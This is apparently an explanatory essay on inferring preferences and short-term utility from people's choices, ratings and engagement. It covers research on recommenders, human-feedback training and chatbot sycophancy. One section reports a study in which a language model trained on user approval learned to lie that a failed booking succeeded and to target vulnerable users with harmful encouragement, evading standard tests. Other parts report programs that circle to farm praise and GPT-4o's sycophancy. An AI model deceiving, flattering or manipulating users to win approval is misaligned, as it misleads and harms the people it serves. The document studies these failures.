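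When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Cara must reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. We can turn that program into an explanation just by adding a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and a rule that she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The result is close to the shortest explanation possible, and it makes everything she does right by definition.

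They argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it must also describe her biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for goods. An explanation would need to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people's standards vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

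This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces Cara's behaviour might store goals and plan how to reach them, since her brain may do something similar. Identifying which part holds the goals might then add very little length. But even if the conjecture is false, the explanation with all the signs reversed would still be a problem. It needs only two extra minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the behavioural model, so a preference for simplicity hardly counts against it.

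Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. The same result applies to people, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones, together with enough data, would determine the rest. Some assumptions seem easy to accept. If people usually do better by their own standards than they would by chance, the explanation with reversed signs is wrong. If Cara looks ahead at all, the explanation in which she simply likes each thing she does is also wrong.

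It is harder to tell whether Cara went home because of present bias or because she had discovered that she disliked the gym. If she got to know the gym well and then asked a friend to fine her for every session she missed, she would probably regard going home as a lapse, which would suggest present bias. This inference, too, assumes that her request reflects what she wants better than her choice to go home does.

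Looking at how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confident play as a sign that he has them. We could tell which goal she has from her reasoning, which starts from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. We could read these steps in a computer program if we knew what its variables meant, but with a person we would have to interpret processes in the brain.

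Any assistant that treats some choices as mistakes has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control from that person. They add that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination. An assistant that wrongly attributed Cara's change of mind to present bias could therefore do more harm than one that took all her choices at face value.

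### When more use means less utility

When a party guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl, the host might reasonably refill it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply this example to online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of each user. They explicitly make the normative assumption that only the reflective system's preferences count as what the user really wants. The platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so any trouble comes from what it infers from their behaviour. A well-meaning assistant could have the same trouble.

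A user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

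On average, the reflective system stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. It would then like to leave, but the impulsive system keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which wastes time worth $W$. If the user visits at all, the expected utility $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

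Moreishness lengthens a visit but lowers its utility. Suppose $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$, and the platform starts with $q=0.5$ and $p=0$. The platform could lengthen visits by making its content more moreish or by keeping it interesting for longer.

| Content | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($q=0.5$, $p=0$) | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish ($p=0.5$) | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish ($p=0.75$) | 5 | 1 |
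| As moreish as the user will accept ($p=0.8$) | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer ($q=2/3$, $p=0$) | 3 | 6 |
| Interesting for much longer ($q=0.8$, $p=0$) | 5 | 10 |

A platform that sees visits grow from two items to five can't tell from their length whether utility has risen from 4 to 10 or fallen from 4 to 1. If it keeps raising $p$ to lengthen visits, $p$ ends up at 0.8, where the user gets no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this happens whenever only moreishness changes. If $p$ goes any higher, the user stops visiting.

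The user quits because the reflective system foresees what the impulsive one will do. Someone who did not foresee it would keep coming back. At $p=0.9$, each visit would give them $4-9=-5$ units on average, and the platform would not have the warning sign of people leaving.

More moreish content can be better for the user if it is also more valuable. For example, if $\bar v$ rises from 3 towards 5 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, utility climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p=0.5$ and then declines. Longer visits can also be worse for the user even when the impulsive system plays no part. With $p=0$, a short instructional video with $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.5$ gives 4 units of utility over two items, while a drawn-out series with $\bar v=1.5$ and $q=0.8$ gives only 2.5 units over five. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the content that keeps people longest is not the best for them, it is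 either more moreish than the best content, or interesting for longer but less valuable per item.

Time spent is still a good guide in some cases. If all content has the same value and none of it is very moreish, people lose little when a platform chooses whatever keeps them longest. With $\bar v=3$ and $p$ never above 0.1, Kleinberg and colleagues' bound limits the loss to a third of a unit per visit. But a platform cannot see $p$ or $\bar v$ directly, so it needs other data to find out whether its content meets these conditions.

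A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after each visit and compare the answers with how long they stayed. When $p$ is greater than $q$, utility eventually falls as visits get longer, and when $q$ is greater than $p$, it eventually rises. In the example with $p=0.75$ and $q=0.5$, a visit of one item gives 2 units on average, a visit of three gives 2.2, and a visit of ten gives $-1.5$. A platform that found this pattern could infer that its content was valuable but hard to stop watching. However, such surveys work only if people account for the value of the time they lost, and participants in the cold-water experiment almost ignored how long the experience lasted.

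Asking people how long they had meant to stay might avoid that problem. If they meant to watch two items and watched five, the three extra items imply $p=0.75$. Minimising the gap between intended and actual viewing would be a mistake, because people who never visit have no gap, and some valuable content is also moreish.

The number of visitors provides evidence without a survey, because people differ in what else they could do with their time. In the example, people visit if their alternative is worth less than 3 units per item when $p=0$, but only if it is worth less than 1.2 when $p=0.75$. With the higher $p$, the platform would see longer visits from fewer people, whereas better content would bring longer visits and more people.

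A platform can also experiment with its design. A suggested break gives the reflective system a chance to take over. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, and people who were only hooked will often leave, so many departures right after a break suggest high moreishness. If more users choose to add breaks as the platform gets better at holding their attention, that suggests the extra time is unwanted. Automatic playback has the opposite effect to a break, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences all depend on the designer being right about how breaks and automatic playback affect the two systems. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural data alone cannot establish those effects.

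## Experiments on learning from people's choices and feedback

People may judge a short stretch of experience, such as Ann's walk, only by what happens in it or also by what it leads to. The mathematics doesn't settle which, but experiments can help. The answer depends partly on whether people are choosing for themselves, rating something afterwards, rewarding a program or comparing two clips.

### Choices

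People often give in to a tempting option while valuing another one more. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that tries to allow for this. It watches a simulated person walk across a grid to find lunch. Each restaurant has an immediate utility, which the person gets on arrival, and a delayed utility, which comes one step later. Suppose the values for two restaurants are these:

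| Restaurant | On arrival | One step later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Vegetarian café | 0 | +8 | 8 |

Alice has to pass the doughnut shop to reach the café. The doughnut gives her a utility of 6 on arrival and $-4$ one step later, and the café meal gives her 8 one step after arrival. She discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$ and doesn't foresee that her preference will change. When the shop is four steps away and the café six, the doughnut is worth $6/5-4/6\approx 0.5$ to her and the café meal $8/8=1$, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth $6-4/2=4$ and the café meal, still two steps away, is worth $8/4=2$, so she goes in.

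A system that treated all mistakes as random noise would probably infer that Alice prefers doughnuts. The program instead considers many possible people, who differ in their utilities, beliefs, impatience, foresight and carelessness, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. Alice is a figure on a grid and has no true utilities, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges.

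In one experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, then saw either Alice's route or that of Beth, who takes a longer way to avoid passing the shop. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Without seeing the earlier trips, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words. They more often mentioned ordinary preferences or mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer branch was open. The program's three most probable explanations matched theirs.

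A third experiment tested whether people would infer a preference that went against most of someone's choices. Fifty judges saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

These results suggest that the program reasons about temptation somewhat as people do. They don't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion. The judges also said only which restaurant the walker preferred overall, not how much of the utility was immediate. Skalse and Abate later proved that a system could not work out Alice's utilities from her behaviour alone, even if it were given her discount function.

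Real choices show the same kind of reversal. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later, and let them choose again when the week was up. Many more people picked the unhealthy snack then than had picked it in advance.

Alice's choice on the spot doesn't cleanly reveal her immediate utility. If both meals were in front of her, the doughnut would be worth $6-4/2=4$ and the café meal $0+8/2=4$. She would be indifferent between them, even though the doughnut gives her 6 more units of immediate utility. If she ordered seven steps ahead, she would value the doughnut at about 0.3 and the café meal at about 0.9. An observer who knew her discount function and how reliably she made each choice could use both choices to work out the immediate and delayed parts, much as Ann's twin made it possible to separate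 the walk from the coffee.

This would work only if Alice's tastes stayed the same between the two choices. Read and van Leeuwen found that people who were hungry when they ordered chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week, so a choice about next week can depend on how someone feels now.

### Ratings after the event

Asking people how an experience felt after it is over avoids the problem of discounting, but it relies on memory, which can mislead them. In the cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, most people chose to repeat the trial with more total pain, because its milder ending made them remember it as less unpleasant.

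The patients who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy gave a better signal of immediate utility. They hardly had to rely on memory, because they were reporting what they felt at that moment, and they rated their discomfort rather than whether the procedure was worthwhile. A patient could find a minute very unpleasant and still be glad to have the test. An assistant that received only an overall rating could not separate these two judgements.

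Feedback to AI systems usually falls between the two. People give it soon after an action or answer, so they have little to remember, but they typically say whether it was good rather than how it felt. Their judgement can therefore include what they expect to happen next.

### Rewards from a human trainer

In early experiments on human feedback, people trained a program by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The program predicted the reward the trainer would give for each action and chose actions that would bring rewards. If these rewards measured only immediate utility, the program should have done best when it chose actions by the sum of all the future rewards it expected.

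Knox and Stone tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* with mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth between two hills until it reaches the top of one. They used recorded feedback from 19 trainers to fit a model of each trainer's rewards, then had a program learn from each model with 15 different discount factors.

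On average, the programs performed worse as the discount factor $\gamma$ rose. With $\gamma=0.99$, 18 of the 19 ended up failing to reach the top within the 400-step limit, and with $\gamma=1$, which gives equal weight to all future rewards, all 19 did. But all 19 collected more reward at $\gamma=1$ than at $\gamma=0$, according to the models that predicted their own trainers' approval.

Knox and Stone attribute this to people giving more praise than blame. Of the 46 trainers whose records they checked, from this task and the game Tetris, 45 gave more positive than negative reward. A program that can collect a little praise each time it goes round in a circle can do so forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the rewards. An average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 units at $\gamma=0.99$, which may be more than the trainer can offer for finishing. The researchers watched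 five of the programs that used $\gamma=1$, and all five went round in circles.

Another possible explanation is that trainers reward an action for what it will lead to. For example, someone training a program to make Ann's trip might reward the walk with 3 units, because it leads to a good coffee, and then reward the coffee with 5. A program that added these rewards would count the coffee twice and value the trip at 8 units, when it is worth only 3 to Ann. With $\gamma=0$, the program would pick whichever action the trainer rated highest at each step.

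We can't tell from the mountain car results how much each explanation contributed. The trainers had also been teaching a program that chose actions to maximise only the next reward, and Knox and Stone suspect that people adapt their feedback to the program they are training. However, other researchers' systems fit the general pattern. Before this study, most programs that learned from human reward had used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, which is low for reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have noticed the trend.

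Later, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) showed that low discount factors are not always necessary. In its experiments, the program kept collecting rewards after it reached the goal, so finishing no longer ended the praise. In simple tasks, programs with high discount factors then learned successfully from human trainers, and they learned more about the purpose of the task than programs with low ones did. But praise caused problems again when the programs mainly updated their estimates for situations close to their current one. The same key presses could therefore work as rewards to add up or as judgments of single actions, depending on the task and the learning method.

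### Comparisons between short clips

Comparisons allow a more direct test of whether people take the future into account. The usual way of fitting a reward function to comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

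They proposed that people instead prefer the clip with the lower regret, meaning the smaller loss compared with the best possible plan. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\,\text{sum of rewards in the clip}+V(\text{end})\,\big]$$

where $V$ is the value of a situation if everything goes as well as possible from then on. For Ann, being at home is worth 3 and being on the street is worth 5. The regret of her walk is $3-(-2+5)=0$, and the regret of staying in is $3-(0+0)=3$. If she compares the two by regret, she prefers the walk by 3 units. If she compares them by summed reward, she prefers staying in by 2.

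To find out which rule fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep costs 50. Each square of ordinary road costs 1 dollar and each square of brick costs 2, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. After playing the game, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

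Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did. The researchers scored each rule by its average error on comparisons they had not used to fit it, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. Regret scored 0.57 and summed reward scored 0.62, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57 and 54 per cent for the answer a person gave. Neither rule predicted individual answers well, partly because people could not easily work out the best route from most squares.

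The evidence that people looked beyond the clip is stronger than this small gap suggests. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the one in which the van's prospects improved more. The correlations were at least 0.3 and very unlikely to be due to chance. When Knox and colleagues plotted all the answers, a change in the van's prospects appeared to count about as much as money gained or lost during the clip.

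The rewards in this game were sums of money that the researchers had explained beforehand, not feelings. The instructions also told people to maximise the van's financial result, which encourages them to think about where it is heading. Someone comparing two massages might think less about the future. But a person giving feedback to an assistant usually has some purpose in mind, so the delivery game is probably closer to that situation than the massage comparison is.

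### What a system learns when it mistakes regret for reward

If people compare clips by regret, a system that expects them to compare summed rewards will learn the wrong quantity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available:

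$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and all others have a negative one. For Ann and Ben, the values are:

| Step | Ann's immediate utility | Ben's immediate utility | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Walk to the street | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Buy coffee | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| Turn back | 0 | −4 | −5 |

The system would therefore learn the same numbers from Ann and Ben, however many comparisons they made. Comparisons between fragments were the most promising way to find out that Ann dislikes the walk and Ben enjoys it, but they can't show this if people judge by regret. The advantages also equal the misleading reward function that always fits Ann's behaviour, under which every future is equally good.

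Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that comparisons by regret make the reward function identifiable. Their result is consistent with the point above, because by "identifiable" they mean only that a system with unlimited comparisons can find a reward function with the same best plans as the person's own. Ben's reward function has the same best plans as Ann's, so a system that finds either one can help either of them get coffee, but it can't tell how the walk feels to them.

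Mistaking advantages for rewards is often harmless when choosing actions. If the advantages are exact, the system still finds the best plan, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why methods based on summed reward work as well as they do. The system doesn't even need to look ahead, because the best action at each step is the one with the highest advantage. But if small errors push the learned advantage of every step in a loop above 0, going round the loop appears better than reaching the goal, and the system may circle forever like the mountain cars.

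The mistake is much more serious for a system meant to measure the short-term component. The learned scores give Ann's walk and coffee zero utility and an evening at home a utility of -3, although she feels nothing unpleasant at home. Those 3 units are the value of the trip she missed. If the system then added a term for her later prospects, it would count part of the future twice. A cutoff cannot prevent this, because the score for the present step already includes the future.

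Knox and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with language models. Developers typically train the model to maximise the learned score of its next answer, without considering the rest of the conversation. That is odd if the score is an immediate reward, because a good question from the model may only help several turns later. This training makes sense if evaluators already allowed for later turns when they compared answers. This is an interpretation of the training method, and the delivery game does not show how evaluators judge language models' answers.

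### Approval of a language model's answers

Evaluators who consider the future in their feedback have to predict it, and a language model can influence their predictions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when a model learns from such feedback. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

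In one setting, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The users' approval reflected their belief that they had a ticket, and it was easier for the model to change that belief than to fix the booking.

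The model also learned to treat users differently. In conversations that resembled therapy, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, but in the booking setting this only replaced the lies with subtler attempts to talk the user out of travelling.

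These experiments show how a model exploits such feedback, but they can't show how often real people give it, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions. Williams and colleagues also found similar problems in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, and later evidence has come from thumbs-up data in real products.

Williams and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience at first and gave better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. They admit that this setup is unrealistic, but the ratings in it did reflect immediate utility. The harm would have come later, so measuring short-term utility more accurately would not have prevented it.

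A few months later, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to keep the model from influencing people's predictions. Evaluators give feedback only after seeing a simulated outcome. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates whether the product meets the customer's needs. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating no longer improves the chatbot's feedback. Liang and colleagues say this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

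They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on feedback given straight after the conversation and one on feedback given after the outcome. Both sets of feedback came from a larger language model that played the customer. They then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants rated the service, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product.

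| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, but those who had used the one trained on immediate feedback ended up with lower utility scores than if they had bought nothing.

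Participants were rating a service meant to help them buy the right thing, and many had believed false claims about the products. The first rating might still be a fair measure of how pleasant the conversation was, since both chatbots may have been equally pleasant to talk to and the disappointment came later.

Among people who used the chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome, those who gave higher first ratings also tended to make better decisions. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Immediate approval was therefore a usable signal when the chatbot was mostly honest, but not once a chatbot had learned to maximise it. A developer who checked the quality of ratings only before training could easily miss this.

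The participants shopped for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had chosen, and they read about the outcome instead of living with a product. The experiment shows that people judge advice better when they have the facts, but it did not measure how the outcome felt. The method also replaces the evaluator's prediction with a simulated one. Simulating a prediction is easy for screen resolution but much harder for whether someone will enjoy a new job.

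### What ratings of AI answers reward

Even without deception, it can be hard to tell what a rating measures. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important they found seven qualities in an AI model's answers, such as being factual or creative. They then held about six conversations each, and in each one they rated up to four answers to their opening message from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

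The length of an answer had the strongest link to its rating, although the survey had not asked about length. Among answers to the same message, those longer by a typical amount scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the message was associated with a gain of 3.7 points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with a loss of 2.1 points. Nobody varied the answers experimentally, so people may have liked the extra information in longer answers rather than the length itself. They tended to see longer answers as more factual.

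Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities were related to their ratings, but only by some measures. People who put creativity first did not give noticeably more credit for a varied vocabulary, which the researchers used to measure creativity in the text. The same was true on average across all seven qualities. But people did give somewhat higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on the qualities they cared about. This suggests that people know roughly which qualities they value, and that a program can't easily detect those qualities in the wording of an answer.

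People's specific requests predicted how length affected their ratings better than their general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. An assistant may therefore learn more from "that was too long" than from a settings page where someone ranks conciseness against accuracy.

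None of this helped much in predicting an individual's choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order. Using information about the particular person added at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11. Participants seemed to differ consistently in how much they liked long answers, but the researchers' estimates of this from two halves of a person's conversations were almost unrelated. Chen and colleagues report that a follow-up of 530 of the participants two years later also found only marginal gains from training on one person's feedback.

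This weakens the argument that short-term utility is easy to learn because a system can check its guesses so often. Six conversations were far too few to learn one person's taste in something as simple as length. An assistant used every day for a year would have much more data, but it would also have to track tastes that vary from one request to the next. In this dataset, the weight people gave to a feature often varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

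### When feedback comes close to immediate utility

Of these signals, reports during an experience are the most direct measure of immediate utility. They work best when people report what they are feeling rather than judge whether the experience was worthwhile. But they are a nuisance to give, and having to rate a dinner every minute may make it less enjoyable. None of the AI experiments collected such reports. The experiments measured success by money in a game, progress in a task, the suitability of a purchase or a later rating, so they can show that feedback includes expectations but not how accurately it reflects feelings.

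Comparisons can work well for complete episodes. Knox and colleagues point out that regret and summed reward give the same answer when two clips start in the same situation, run until nothing further is at stake, and don't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter which rule people use. A Thai and an Italian dinner at the same price come close to meeting these conditions if neither affects the next day. The comparison gives the total utility of each dinner, not how that utility changes over the evening, but an assistant whose cutoff is the end of the evening needs only the total.

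The person also has to know what happened, and the system must not be able to raise its score by misleading them. Asking the next morning helps with both, because by then the diner knows whether the restaurant had a table and whether the fish was fresh. But the diner then has to rely on memory, so a good dessert could make up for an hour's wait that was miserable at the time.

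## Deployed recommenders and chat assistants trained on user approval

An assistant that asks one person each morning about the previous night's dinner gets one answer a day. Social media companies and chatbot developers can record what many millions of people click, watch and approve of, and they can test changes on some users before releasing them to everyone. If a shortage of feedback were the main obstacle to learning short-term utility, these companies should have overcome it.

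Deployed recommenders and chat assistants have become good at predicting immediate signals such as clicks and thumbs-ups. It is harder to find out whether people are later glad of what they clicked on or approved.

### Engagement and stated preferences

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with a list of the latest tweets from the accounts a person followed. They collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 recruited American users would have seen under each system. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

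The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the plain list, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People liked Twitter's selection very slightly more overall than the plain list, but they liked its political tweets less. The overall gain is modest for a system that had learned from so much behaviour, because the plain list made no predictions, though it did benefit from people's choices of whom to follow. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so the extra time was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

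Twitter's ranking also selected more tweets that were hostile to one political side, and the tweets it chose left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Because Milli and colleagues collected both sets of tweets for the same person at the same time, the difference in content must come from the ranking. The study can't show whether months of reading such tweets change anyone's feelings or opinions. Milli and colleagues mention another study that measured the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's rankings over two weeks to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

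They also estimated what people would have seen if Twitter had ranked tweets by their answers, by taking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty and breaking ties at random. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranking. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

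A system can follow people's stated preferences more closely and still have side effects they were not asked to judge. Their answers aren't necessarily wrong, since people may sincerely prefer to read their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties according to whether a tweet was hostile, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. That rule adds a social goal to what users said they wanted. All of these results come from re-ranking tweets using answers people had already given, and nobody used the new feeds. Engagement had also determined about half of the available tweets.

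In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the values expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 American users and related them to how far X promoted each post. They attribute the misalignment to tensions within engagement itself, though their analysis is evidence of association.

### Time people would rather not spend

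Someone can want to see each of a hundred tweets and still regret the hour it took to read them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used a randomised experiment to study how much time people choose to spend on social media. They temporarily paid people to use it less and let them set limits on their own future screen time. The study took place in 2020 and included about 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' summary, *Digital addiction*.

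The payments still affected people's use after they ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Letting people set limits also reduced use substantially. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as evidence of self-control problems, because someone content with how they spent their time would have had little reason to set a limit that changed it.

They fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The experiment shows that the payments and limits reduced social media use, but the 31 per cent also depends on the model's assumptions. If that share applied to someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media, that person would spend 69 minutes without the self-control problem. An assistant that measured utility by viewing time would count the other 31 minutes as a benefit, which is the mistake that the two-system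 model of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts.

Screen-time limits are a useful signal because people set them before they are tempted, although an assistant that follows them has to assume, as with Cara's gym plan, that the earlier choice should take priority. The limits may also understate people's self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their lack of self-control, and someone who expects to stop after half an hour has little reason to set a limit.

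### Whether people come back

Some companies now try to look further ahead than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images called Pins, tries to increase retention, meaning that users return and remain active. Retention is hard to optimise directly because a return visit may come long after a recommendation and have many other causes. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts retention.

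The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict who would do this from what they did on one day in between. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model would rate the first as more likely to become one 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

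Clicks were an unreliable sign of regular use. People who clicked on more Pins than they usually did were more likely to become regular users, but once the researchers allowed for how many Pins each person had seen, more clicking predicted less regular use. Saving Pins was a good sign with or without that adjustment, and so was following one Pin to a series of related ones, which Pinterest's engineers call a "rabbit hole". Longer visits were also a good sign, as the median time until the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after visits of more than five minutes than after briefer ones.

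Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are observational. Someone planning a wedding might save many images and return often because of the wedding, whatever Pinterest recommended. The company then changed its ranking to favour Pins that lead to deeper exploration and avoid those that people open and abandon within a second. In live tests, engagement and retention were higher among users with the change than among those without it, which is evidence that the new ranking caused people to return more. Pinterest now uses the approach in its home feed, search results and notifications.

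However, retention measures the company's success, not the user's welfare. The person planning a wedding may return because Pinterest is useful, while someone else returns out of habit and wishes they didn't. Allcott and colleagues' evidence on habits makes the second case hard to dismiss. Pinterest still infers value from behaviour when it moves its target from the next click to retention over the next fortnight. It would have to ask users whether they welcome the additional visits, or offer them limits and see who accepts.

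### Hearts and thumbs

Chatbot developers can collect ratings as well as behaviour, but ratings given straight after an answer have also caused problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them without good reason. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

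OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. The company also wrote that the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

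OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release. These trials measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so they were likely to miss the same problems as the new reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were positive.

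This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and several things had changed at once. Based on it, the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't tell how much.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta isolated the effect of one such signal. They trained a chatbot to earn Love reactions, heart emojis that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer is to get one. They then rewarded the chatbot for high predictions as well as for helpfulness and safety.

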